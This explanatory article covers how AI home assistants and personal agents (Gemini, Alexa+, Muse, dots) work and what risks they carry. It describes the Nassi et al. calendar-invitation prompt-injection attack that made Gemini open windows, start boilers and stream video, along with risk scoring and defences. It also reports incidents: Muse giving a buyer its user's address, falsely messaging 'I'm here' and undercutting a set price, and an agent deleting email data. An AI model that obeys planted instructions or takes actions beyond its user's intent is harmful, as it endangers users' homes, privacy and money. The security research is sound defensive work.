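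Language models still depend on other software to operate devices. For Alexa+, Amazon built a new system to connect its models to tens of thousands of services and devices. The system uses "experts", Amazon's term for groups of systems, instructions and connections to other programs that each handle one kind of task. One kind of expert controls smart-home products such as Philips Hue lights and Roborock vacuum cleaners, and another makes restaurant reservations. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says Alexa+ sends each request to the model or service that suits it best.

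Gemini has a similar structure. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's assistants worked in early 2025. A central model, called the orchestrator, planned the steps and gave each one to a specialised agent. For instance, the calendar agent could read and change events, and the Google Home agent had tools for lights, thermostats, locks and other appliances.

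Suppose a parent says at eleven at night, "We're going up to bed, but Gran's still reading in the front room." An assistant designed this way might respond as follows.

1. Software turns the speech into text and passes it to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator concludes that the family wants the lights off everywhere except the front room, the bedrooms cooler, the boiler off and the front door locked.
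3. The home agent writes a separate command for each device, such as 16 °C for the upstairs thermostat, "off" for the boiler and "lock" for the door.
4. Other software checks that the family's account may control these devices and sends them the commands.
5. The devices report their new settings, and the assistant tells the parent what it has changed.

An older assistant would have needed a separate instruction for nearly every device but would not have had to guess. Here the model has guessed that nobody needs the boiler, although it may also heat the front room.

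A wrong guess about a door matters more than one about a lamp, and Google at first treated the two differently. 9to5Google reported that the Gemini phone app could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and instead gave the user a link to the separate Google Home app. According to the same site, a later version let people control lights without unlocking the phone but still opened the Home app for locks and cameras. Separating harmless devices from sensitive ones this way is sensible, provided every device is in the right group. The restrictions 9to5Google listed did not mention windows, for example.

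Gemini for Home was still in early access in November 2026, more than a year after Google announced it. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, reported that Google had made common commands for lights and thermostats faster. Google had also fixed a fault that could make Gemini lose track of the conversation when a user turned off the living-room lights and soon asked for them back on. Infobae reported that the same update let users control devices during longer spoken conversations.

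Owners of Google speakers will soon lose the option of going back to the older assistant. Google will remove Google Assistant from speakers and displays on 2 August 2027, according to Infobae's *Google Assistant desaparecerá de los altavoces de Google en 2027* (2026). It had already removed the assistant from Android phones and tablets, according to Engadget's *Google is finally retiring the Nest app early next year* (2026). Google will also close the Nest app in January 2027 and move its thermostats, cameras and a door lock to the Google Home app, partly to give owners new Gemini features.

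A language model's ability to find a command in ordinary language also creates a security problem. An older assistant could read the title of a calendar event aloud but would not treat it as a request. A language model may mistake the title for a request, as in the example of the burglar's invitation.

### An invitation that opened a window

In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security firm SafeBreach, tested whether a stranger could exploit this. They attacked Gemini's web version, its phone app and the version of Google Assistant that ran on Gemini. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a way to send them an invitation, email or shared document.

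In the attack on a home, the researchers sent a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for the assistant. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, which led the calendar agent to fetch the title and pass it to the orchestrator. When the user then thanked Gemini, the orchestrator followed the planted instructions and called the Google Home agent. In separate tests, the agent opened a window, started a boiler and turned on the lights.

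Google had built in two protections that should have made this harder. Each specialised agent kept its working text private, and only the orchestrator could start another agent. But the orchestrator had to see the calendar agent's answer to help the user, and that answer contained the planted title. The delay until the user's next message also helped the attack, because the orchestrator called the home agent in response to something the user had said.

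The paper covers 14 scenarios in all. Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each one:

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Opening a window; streaming video of the user; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very High | Stealing details of meetings; phishing, or tricking the user into revealing passwords or card numbers |
| High | Starting a boiler; turning on lights; reading out abuse; finding the user's location |
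| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation saved in the assistant's long-term memory |

The video attack shows how an assistant can give an attacker access to a phone's other apps. Gemini could open links on an Android phone, so a planted instruction made it open a Zoom meeting that the attacker controlled. Zoom, which had its own permission to use the camera, then switched it on. Opening a web page in the same way revealed the user's approximate location to the page's owner. Both attacks required only that Gemini open a link, as it could not yet operate other apps by tapping the screen at the time.

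The researchers did not demonstrate all 14 scenarios. They took the disinformation attack from earlier work by another researcher. They argued that phishing would work because they had already made Gemini present a link of their choice, and that an attacker could build a worm by extending their theft of emails. They ran all the experiments on their own accounts and devices, in their own homes. The experiments show that the attacks were possible against products in public use, but provide no evidence that anyone had used them to harm the public.

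### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from a car security standard. They scored the likelihood of each attack as the mean of six factors, each from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack.

| Factor | Typical attack in the study | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | An ordinary laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | The skills of a computing graduate | 2 |
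| Opportunity | Possible at any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| The user's part | Something people do often, such as asking about meetings | 2 |

The six scores total 15, so the mean is 2.5, which counts as "very likely" because it is at least 2.4. The paper's list of scores appears to give 3 for knowledge, which would raise the mean to 2.67 but leave the category unchanged. Phishing is only "likely" because it scores 0 for the user's part, since the victim must also type in a password or card number.

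The researchers judged the impact separately for four kinds of damage (financial, operational, safety and privacy), on a scale from negligible to critical. The overall impact is the highest of the four:

impact = max(financial, operational, safety, privacy)

Taking the highest prevents three harmless results from hiding a dangerous one, as an average might. A matrix then combines impact and likelihood. Three of its five rows are enough to follow the paper's results:

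| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very High | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very High |
| Unlikely | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The top row shows how much the device matters. In the next table, the attacker and the kind of invitation are the same, the likelihood is still "very likely", and only damage to safety counts.

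| What the assistant does | Possible result | Safety impact | Risk from safety alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a boiler | Little effect on the home | Moderate | High |
| Opens a window | A burglar gets in | Severe | Very High |
| Takes over a moving car | Somebody dies | Critical | Critical |

The risk rises by two levels only because the device has changed. The attack is no more difficult, and the model's weakness is the same. The researchers used a car only to illustrate what a critical safety impact means, and did not hijack one.

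When the paper counts all four kinds of damage, it rates the open window Critical instead of Very High, because someone could photograph the occupants through it. The boiler remains High because its financial and operational impacts are minor. One device can therefore cause several kinds of harm at once, even before an agent controls a whole house or many houses.

The ratings depend on the researchers' assumptions, such as that the invitation would appear in the victim's calendar. Google lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people keep the default setting, and that the attacker may in any case be a colleague, a spouse or a former friend.

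If a cautious user had to accept the invitation first, the score for the user's part might be 1 instead of 2, which would lower the mean from 2.5 to 2.33 and the likelihood to "likely". On safety alone, the window would then have the same High rating as the boiler. The harm also depends on the occupants and the season. A boiler that starts in an empty flat wastes some money, but an attacker who turns off a frail grandmother's heating in January could do more harm than one who opens her window in June.

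None of the six factors measures how often the model obeys the planted instructions or how many people would want to plant them, so "very likely" means that an attack is easy to attempt. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they are not always consistent. For example, the impact of disinformation is described as minor in the text, which should make its risk Medium, but the final rating is Low.

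Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a High to Critical risk, but their list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. They may have counted the video attack twice, because they carried it out with both an invitation and an email. That would make 11 out of 15, or 73%. Either figure supports the conclusion that most of the scenarios deserved urgent attention.

### Google's response and the remaining risk

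The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them before publication. In its reply, which the paper includes, Google lists three main changes. Gemini now requires confirmation for more kinds of sensitive action, including device control and actions that involve several apps. It also screens links more strictly and uses a classifier to check the content it reads for malicious instructions. Google says it repeated the original attacks and many variations in internal tests, and introduced the defences for all users before the paper came out.

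In its shorter statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed attacks on its working products. In the longer version, Google credits the researchers with helping it to "spot and shut down" a new kind of attack.

Nassi and colleagues proposed defences of their own. One would require the user's consent before an assistant that has read outside material can start another agent or app. Another would run a request twice, with and without the outside material, and ask the user to confirm if the results differ. In the window attack, the assistant would open the window only in the run that included the invitation, so the difference would reveal the attack. The check might also interrupt legitimate requests, such as a family's request to set tomorrow's heating according to their calendar.

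The researchers estimated that a combination of such defences would reduce every risk to Medium or lower. Six scenarios, including the window and the video attack, would be rated Medium. Four, including the boiler, would be Low, and the other four would be Very Low. A successful attack would be just as harmful but less likely, because the researchers expect that it would require advanced AI skills, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation.

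With these assumptions, the six factors score 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, for a mean of 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If one factor scored a point more, perhaps because a skilled attacker could manage without the expensive processors, the mean would rise to 1.33 and the attack would become "moderately likely". Under the paper's matrix, all the severe and critical scenarios would then return to High. The researchers had criticised the industry for assuming that attackers need rare expertise and costly equipment, so there is some reason to be cautious about their own estimate, which depends on the same assumption.

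The estimate also concerns the defences that the researchers proposed, which only partly overlap with those Google introduced. Google's evidence for its own defences comes from internal tests, and its statement includes no success rates. Outsiders therefore cannot work out from the estimate or the statement how often a planted invitation would still succeed.

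## How the risk grows as an agent controls more devices

The attacks on Gemini showed that one planted invitation can do more harm when the agent controls a window than when it controls a boiler. An agent that controls both, along with a bank account and a front door, can do more harm still. The total risk also depends on how many people use such agents. Nobody has measured this risk directly, but Stein's study of 177,436 tools, published in March 2026, is the best evidence of what people connect their agents to.

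### Which tools people give their agents

Stein searched GitHub for self-described MCP servers and added those listed in Smithery, a registry, which produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 discard documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers. The model then classified their tools.

To check the results, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts. Six experts agreed with it only 72% of the time on whether a server gives access to a narrow or a general environment, so the figures for general tools are less certain.

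Stein estimated use from monthly downloads at two sites where programmers get software packages. Tools that take actions rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Tools for particular programs drove the early part of that rise, and general tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer later gained the most. Total downloads also grew, from about 80,000 a month to 14 million.

The study identifies five changes that enlarge agents' action space, or what they are able to do.

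| Change | In the house | What Stein found |
|---|---|---|
| From reading to acting | From reading the tariff to setting the thermostat | Among tools from registered companies, acting tools rose from 21% to 71% of downloads |
| From narrow to general environments | From one thermostat to a browser with the family's logins | General tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads |
| From low to high stakes | From a lamp to a bank account | Servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in 13 months |
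| From a few uses to many tasks and places | From one family to homes in many countries | Software and IT servers still made up 90% of downloads, and about half of downloads came from the US |
| From tools people write to tools AI helps to write | From a boiler maker's tool to one the agent wrote itself | The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% to 62% |

Most tools that take actions served jobs with medium stakes, such as computer administration, but a few public servers manage medication, file taxes or navigate drones. Stein rated the stakes using a US survey of workers about how much their decisions affect other people. The rating therefore describes the occupation and may not fit the tool. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

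The download figures have larger gaps. They cover 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and leave out companies' private tools and the ready-made connections inside chatbots. A download doesn't show that an agent ever used any of the server's tools. Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with one reading tool and nine acting tools adds nine acting uses even if the agent only reads. The figures may mostly show what programmers are trying out. They are good evidence that agents are gaining the power to act, but they can't show how many families have given an agent control of their heating.

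### A simple model of expected harm

More tools do not always mean much more harm. A calculator adds almost none, while a single payment tool can add a lot. The difference is easier to see in a simple model, which is this reference's own and not taken from any study. It adds up the harm to expect from each kind of action an agent takes:

expected harm = Σ *n* × *p* × *L* × *u*

For each kind of action, *n* is the number of actions in a year and *p* is the chance that one goes wrong through a mistake, misuse or misalignment. *L* is the average loss from an uncorrected error, and *u* is the share of errors that nobody catches or undoes in time. The table applies the model to the heating agent and two later additions, using invented numbers.

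| Action | *n* | *p* | *L* | *u* | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the thermostat | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £3 | 50% | £3 |
| Set the boiler's hours | 400 | 1 in 1,000 | £10 | 50% | £2 |
| Change the electricity supplier | 2 | 1 in 50 | £300 | 50% | £6 |
| Lock or unlock the front door | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | £400 | 50% | £20 |

If the agent controls only the heating, the family can expect to lose £5 a year. Adding a browser that can change the supplier raises this to £11, and adding a front-door lock raises it to £31. The agent is ten times more reliable with the lock than with the thermostat, yet the lock accounts for almost two thirds of the total. The £400 loss from an unlocked door is an average, since most unlocked doors lead to no theft and a few let in a burglar who takes property worth thousands of pounds.

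Whether these losses are worth accepting depends on what the agent saves. If it cuts the heating bill by £150, an expected loss of £5 is worth it. Letting it control the lock saves the family a few seconds at the door, which might not be worth an expected loss of £20. If a parent approves each unlocking and stays attentive enough to catch nine in ten of the errors that would otherwise get through, *u* falls from 50% to 5% and the expected loss falls to £2.

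The result also depends on how finely one divides the actions. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 thermostat changes happen on freezing nights when the grandmother is alone, and that an uncorrected error would cost £5,000 in medical care. Those 20 changes add £50 a year, more than the rest of the table combined. Averaging over all 2,000 changes could easily hide this. Money is also a poor measure of the harm to her.

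Real values for these factors are scarce. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) explains why *u* tends to be higher for agents than for chatbots. Software can filter out a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't take back an email or payment that an agent has already sent.

For *p*, Li and colleagues cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. That figure comes from older models and tasks chosen to expose risky behaviour, so it would be far too high for routine thermostat changes, but it does show that *p* depends heavily on what people ask an agent to do.

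### How sources and devices multiply

Each new device adds a term to the sum. It also gives strangers another target for prompt injection.

Suppose the family's agent reads five sources that contain text written by other people: email, calendar invitations, web pages, shared documents and restaurant reviews. It controls four devices: the thermostat, the boiler, a window and the front door. Any source might carry an instruction for any device, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 routes for an attack. If the family doubles the number of sources and the number of devices, there are 10 × 8 = 80 routes.

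This makes it easy to overlook the effect of one new connection. A family that lets the original agent read a recipe site is probably thinking only about cooking, but it has added four routes, including one from the site to the front door.

Devices can also do more harm together than separately. Unlocking a door while the alarm is on may bring the police, and turning off the alarm while the door is locked may do no harm. An agent that does both can let a burglar in unnoticed. Going from four devices to eight raises the number of possible pairs from 6 to 28.

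The risk depends on both the number of routes and how independent they are. If each route had a separate 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 18% for 20 routes and 55% for 80. But all the routes pass through the same model. If that model had a 1% chance of following every planted instruction and otherwise followed none, the chance of a successful attack would stay at 1% however many routes there were, but when an attack succeeded, every route would work. Real agents probably fall between these extremes.

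Splitting the work between two agents can reduce the number of routes. If the family gives five sources and four devices to one agent and the remaining five sources and four devices to the other, the number of routes falls from 80 to 40, as long as the agents cannot pass text to each other.

### A million homes with the same model

The same question, whether failures happen separately or together, matters much more across many homes. Imagine a million homes with the same heating agent, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure on any given day. The average is

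1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 failure a day

This average stays the same if the homes fail independently, in groups, or all at once. Almost everything else changes.

| How homes fail | Days with a failure | Chance of any failure in ten years | Homes affected on a bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 63% of days | Practically certain | About 6 on the worst day in ten years |
| In groups of 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | 97% | 1,000 |
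| All together | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 1,000,000 |

If six families lose their heating on the same day, each can call an engineer or stay with neighbours, but if a million do, there are not enough engineers and the neighbours have no heating either. In the model, both the loss and the share of errors that nobody can fix increase with the number of simultaneous failures. Adding up the harm one home at a time therefore underestimates the total when homes can fail together.

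Simultaneous failures are also hard to predict. If all the homes fail together, the agent's maker has a 99.6% chance of seeing no failure in ten years. The maker might reasonably conclude that its agent is safer than a competitor's agent that fails in each home separately and produces a complaint most days.

Correlated failure occurs when many agents fail at once because they share a model, an update or a flaw. According to Stein, we should expect some correlated failure because many agents run on the same few models, and a fault in one model can affect every agent built on it. Stein warns that a single bad update could cause failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. A stranger could have a similar effect by sending the same planted invitation to many people.

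However, homes have different devices, layouts and calendars, so the same model may make an error in one and not in another. A company can also test an update on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. A smaller group of homes failing together is more likely than the extreme case of a million.

Agents could cause trouble together even if none of them makes an error. If a million of them read the same electricity tariff, each may sensibly set a water heater to start at two in the morning, when power is cheapest. Every family saves money, but the grid has to supply a million water heaters that start at the same moment.

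### Whether appliances could cause a blackout

A power grid has to match supply to demand continuously. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal level (50 hertz in Britain, 60 in North America). If it drops too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Grid operators keep power in reserve to prevent this. As a last resort, they use load shedding, which automatically cuts off some customers so that the rest keep their supply.

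*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated what would happen if an attacker switched on many internet-connected appliances at once. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak, a 1% rise in demand, equal to about 210,000 air conditioners at 1 kilowatt each, made 263 power lines fail and cut off 86% of demand. In a much smaller test grid, a 30% rise made every generator disconnect.

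Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully modelled load shedding and similar protections, so their results might show only the worst case. All the appliances would also have to be on the same grid. Air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden surge harder to produce.

A reply the next year, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019), included the protections in its simulation of a large North American grid, along with the time each protective device takes to respond.

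| Sudden rise in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 800,000 | No protection needed |
| 10% | More than 8 million | Load shedding cuts 5% of demand, and the frequency steadies |
| 30% | About 24 million | Repeated load shedding; parts of the grid drift apart in frequency, but no immediate blackout |

The Polish result surprised Huang and colleagues, because grid operators must be able to lose their largest power station without cutting anyone off. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve, and 1% of its peak demand is only about 700 megawatts. The researchers suspect that the modelled Polish grid did not meet this standard. They also point out that an attacker who repeats a surge loses some of the hijacked appliances each time, because load shedding turns them off.

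Their reassurance assumes that operators follow the rules, that protective equipment works and that the attacker's appliances are spread evenly across the grid. Some past blackouts began when a misconfigured device failed to respond. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) found that an attacker who knew more about the grid could do more damage with fewer appliances.

A more recent study, *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025), used a model of Great Britain's grid released by the national grid operator, with total demand of about 40,000 megawatts. In the model, a sudden rise in demand of 1,027 megawatts, or 2.6%, eventually lowered the frequency to 48.8 hertz, the level at which automatic load shedding begins. The frequency recovered to nearly 50 hertz after the grid cut 5% of demand. With 500 megawatts of fast-acting batteries, a rise of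 1,541 megawatts was needed to trigger load shedding.

At 5 kilowatts each, about 205,000 water heaters would produce the smaller surge. If each of the imagined million homes had one, there would be almost five times that many. A surge from household agents is therefore worth planning for, though the study does not show that one is likely. Maksud and Lakshminarayana assume that an attacker already controls the appliances, and they base their model on a 2013 grid plan. The outcome in their model is a controlled power cut, which is bad for the customers affected but much less serious than a grid collapse.

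The surge also has to be unexpected to be dangerous. Operators forecast demand from past behaviour, so if a million heaters start at two every morning, the operator will learn to have enough power ready. Trouble is more likely on the first night, or on the first night after a model update shifts the start time to three. If each agent waited a random number of minutes before turning on its heater, much of the problem would disappear.

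The UK plans cyber security rules for organisations that control large electrical loads, such as electric-car charging firms. Maksud and Lakshminarayana suggest using thresholds like theirs to decide which organisations the rules cover. By that reasoning, the rules should cover a company whose assistant can turn 200,000 water heaters on or off, even if the company has never sold electricity.

The likelihood of such an attack is still a matter of opinion. The news site Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory thought such attacks were unlikely at the time but might become more likely later. The same article described software that plans power flows to withstand a sudden 9% rise in demand. On a test grid, it raised operating costs by about 6%.

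### From a blackout to a lasting catastrophe

Some writers fear that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step toward such an outcome is not evidence for the other steps. A local failure, such as a blackout, would have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and society would then have to be unable to recover.

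The evidence on household agents has large gaps. Nassi and colleagues showed, in their own homes, that planted text could make an assistant start a boiler. Nobody has shown that the same attack would work in hundreds of thousands of homes on one grid within seconds. The British and North American simulations suggest that if it did, load shedding would usually contain the effects.

Huang and colleagues expect that if the protections failed too, restarting a whole grid would take several days. A blackout that long in winter could kill many people, especially the old or ill. But societies have recovered from very large blackouts, such as the one in 2003 that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

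Household appliances alone are therefore unlikely to cause a permanent catastrophe. The danger would be greater if the same models also ran payments, communications and the grid's control rooms, because a shared fault could then disable the services people need to repair the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki say failures might not stay isolated because of this kind of dependence, but add that dependence alone does not show the damage would be permanent. They also describe a slower process in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. That risk depends less on how many devices an agent controls than on whether people keep the skills and authority to manage without it.

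### What could keep the harm small

Appliances have physical limits, which is one reason to doubt that more devices mean much more danger. A 5-kilowatt heater cannot draw 50 kilowatts, whatever an agent tells it to do, and this limits *L* for one device. The argument is strong for a boiler or a lamp but weaker for a window or a lock, because opening is normal for both and the harm comes from when it happens. A limit on each home also does not prevent a large total across a million homes, as the grid studies show.

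People could control all these appliances before language models had tools. In 2018, Soltan and colleagues described air conditioners and water heaters that people could switch on and off through phone apps, smart thermostats, Amazon Echo and Google Home. By then, criminals had also taken over about 600,000 internet-connected devices in an attack known as Mirai. Some of the expected harm therefore existed before agents, and it would be unfair to attribute it to them.

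An agent should be compared with an ordinary app controlling the same house. The agent leaves *L* unchanged because it controls the same boiler. It raises *n* because it acts even when nobody is tapping a screen. It may also raise *p*, because an attacker who once had to break into an account or a device may now only need to send an invitation. An agent can also reduce harm, for instance by noticing that somebody has left the oven on.

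Developers can reasonably reply that models are becoming more reliable, which lowers *p*, but people also give a more reliable agent more to do. If the error rate halves while the number of actions triples, expected harm rises by half. Stein's monthly download figures grew about 175-fold. Downloads are not actions, but error rates are unlikely to have fallen that fast. People may also check a reliable agent less, which raises *u*. They did check less at the software company where AI came to write most of the code.

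There is also no single error rate that falls steadily. Li and colleagues put twelve models through four safety tests and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which gave no evidence that the tests ranked the models alike. A model that seldom obeys planted text may still misuse a tool or break a rule to reach its target. Four tests are not many, but the finding makes it hard to treat a good score on one of them as proof that *p* has fallen for every device in a house.

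Li and colleagues also describe a failure that becomes more likely as agents take on longer jobs. When software summarises the earlier part of a long conversation, the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", which raises both *p* and *u* partway through the job. Agents have taken destructive actions after losing such instructions, with no attacker involved.

Stein writes that structural risks, which arise from using agents on a large scale, are "mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". This is the hardest objection to answer with data, because nobody has measured the chance that a great many agents will fail together. Stein's examples include agents that overwhelm emergency phone lines, or that all withdraw money at once and cause a bank run. The objection does not apply to ordinary errors in a single house, such as the cold front room.

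A clean record is weak evidence against rare failures that happen everywhere at once, as in the example of the million homes, but neither the record nor our ability to imagine such failures is evidence that they will happen. It would be more useful to measure things that already exist, such as how many homes depend on one model, how much electrical load one company can switch within a minute, and how many customers receive an update on the same day. Stein reports that some regulators have begun doing something similar by tracking how much critical organisations rely on a few language models.

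## 2026: personal agents reach the mass market

A personal agent has lasting access to one person's accounts and keeps working after that person closes the app. In early 2026 the best-known example was OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It appealed mostly to enthusiasts. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted agents that were as proactive as OpenClaw but more accessible.

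Meta had already had a warning about the risks of personal agents. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at the company, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it accidentally deleted data. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) lists her case among several like it.

### What the new agents can reach

Meta announced its own agent, Muse, on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can use a browser, fill in forms, send emails, book travel and negotiate on its user's behalf. Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which also stores the user's data and logins. A second agent on the same machine, called Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. By default, Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something.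 Users can also let it read their email without letting it send any.

Muse can use passwords and payment cards but cannot see them. For purchases, the payment company Stripe generates a card number that works only once. Hiding passwords from the agent protects well against a stranger tricking it into revealing them, but much less well against the agent misusing an account, because Muse does not need the password once it has logged in.

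OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which are available only to paying customers. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that a dot can use apps from a catalogue of more than 4,000 and has its own browser and cloud computer.

A dot can look through the apps its user has connected even when it has no task, which OpenAI calls proactive research. In this mode it can read the apps and save private notes, but it can't send messages, change anything in the apps or control a browser, and users can't lift these restrictions. Separating reading from acting is sensible, though it may not stop every prompt injection. An instruction planted in an email could end up in the dot's notes, and the dot might read them later during a task that allows it to act. OpenAI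 would then have to rely on the safety checks it applies to every action.

Google introduced its agent, Gemini Spark, to a limited group in May. More subscribers received it in July, according to Sharma's *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (2026). On 17 November Google renamed it Tasks in Gemini and began offering it free in the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Clubic's *L’agent IA de Gemini peut désormais appeler le garagiste*. It works with Gmail and Google Calendar, and GSMinfo's *Google зробила свого ШІ-агента Gemini Tasks безкоштовним* reports that it also works with more than 60 outside apps and services.

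In the United States, the agent can also call businesses, sign in to websites with saved passwords and pay through Google Pay. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, had it deal with a warning light in his car. It found two garages, called both at once, introduced itself as an AI and put an appointment in his calendar, all in under five minutes by his account.

Google designed the agent to ask before it places an order, but users can approve orders in advance and set a spending limit. Users who approve in advance lose the chance to notice a mistake before the agent places the order, though the limit caps what the mistake can cost.

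Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company X, has been in beta since August. At least one customer has given it access to his Gmail inbox.

### What each permission adds

The journalist Casey Newton tried a dot soon after the launch. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that it helped him complete a form for an insurance broker by finding his lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. Without access to the lease or the budget documents, it would have had to ask him for them. The dot also declined an invitation to a radio show because the date clashed with his calendar. He didn't have to write the email himself, but if the dot had misread the calendar, he might have missed a show he could have attended.

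The same exchange applies in an ordinary house.

| Permission | What the agent can do for a family | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | Find subscriptions that nobody uses | Miss one, or report one that doesn't exist |
| Send email | Cancel the subscriptions | Cancel the home insurance |
| Pay by card | Buy a replacement for a broken kettle | Buy the wrong one, or six |
| Reply to buyers on a marketplace | Sell an old bicycle | Give a stranger the family's address |

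However, an agent's usefulness and risk do not have to grow at the same rate. Chris Franco, a marketing entrepreneur in New York, told CBS News (*Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data*) that he let Muse and Grok Bot search his inbox for receipts and list them in a spreadsheet. The job took ten minutes instead of the hours he thought he would have needed, and it turned up a few subscriptions to cancel. Nearly all of that benefit came from letting the agents read his email. Letting them cancel subscriptions too would have saved him perhaps a few more minutes, but they could then have canceled something he wanted.

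Letting an agent read personal data creates problems of its own. An inbox contains messages from friends and relatives who never agreed to let an agent read them. If a user disconnects an app from a dot, the dot keeps whatever it has saved from that app. Users cannot view or edit its individual memories, so the only way to remove one is to reset the dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks.

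Permissions can cover more than the user had in mind when granting them. Dots share app permissions with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so an agent that works unattended can later use a connection that somebody made for a chatbot.

### A buyer at the door

In late September Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Within a day, according to *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Muse agreed to sell a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late that night, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and did not know about the sale.

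The buyer had driven for half an hour and left angry, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. Muse only told Robb afterwards what it had done.

The Associated Press found that Robb had given Muse permission to share his address without realizing it. When he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, he chose "always allow". He assumed that Muse would still check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer. TechRadar's article says instead that Muse gave out the address without permission.

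The message saying Robb was at home was a different kind of failure, because Muse had no way of knowing where he was, as it acknowledged in its apology. It also appears to have offered another item for $100 below the minimum he had set, which Meta admitted was an error. A more reliable model would probably have respected the minimum. It might still have given out the address, because that was part of arranging a pickup under the permission it had.

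The case also shows a gap in Muse's default settings. Meta's examples of sensitive actions are sending an email and making a purchase, which don't cover a reply to a Marketplace buyer. Most such replies are harmless, but this one contained a home address. Programmers can easily sort actions by type, but the harm from a message depends on its content and recipient. Muse could ask the user before it first gives any stranger an address or telephone number, which would interrupt the user only occasionally.

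Robb lost a sale and the buyer wasted an evening, though the two later made amends. Meta contacted Robb about what had gone wrong, and he disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He pointed out that the visit could have been much worse for somebody more vulnerable. He said he would still consider using Muse again, and he has since been testing Grok Bot.

### Incidents, tests and warnings

A second complaint about Muse remains in dispute. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that a user must turn on two settings before this can happen. Aten says he turned on neither. In early October Apple announced new controls on what agents can access on a Mac, without naming Muse or any other product.

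These few cases cannot show how often personal agents fail. Robb and Aten publish for a living and Yue is well known in her field, so their stories spread quickly. Someone with no audience whose agent overpays for a kettle will probably return the kettle and not write about it. The many people whose agents work well also have little reason to report it.

In tests before Muse's launch, prompt injection sometimes got past its safeguards, the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports. Both these tests and the invoice attack that Cloudsine carried out in a simulated bank demonstrated weaknesses that a criminal could use, but no customer lost anything in either.

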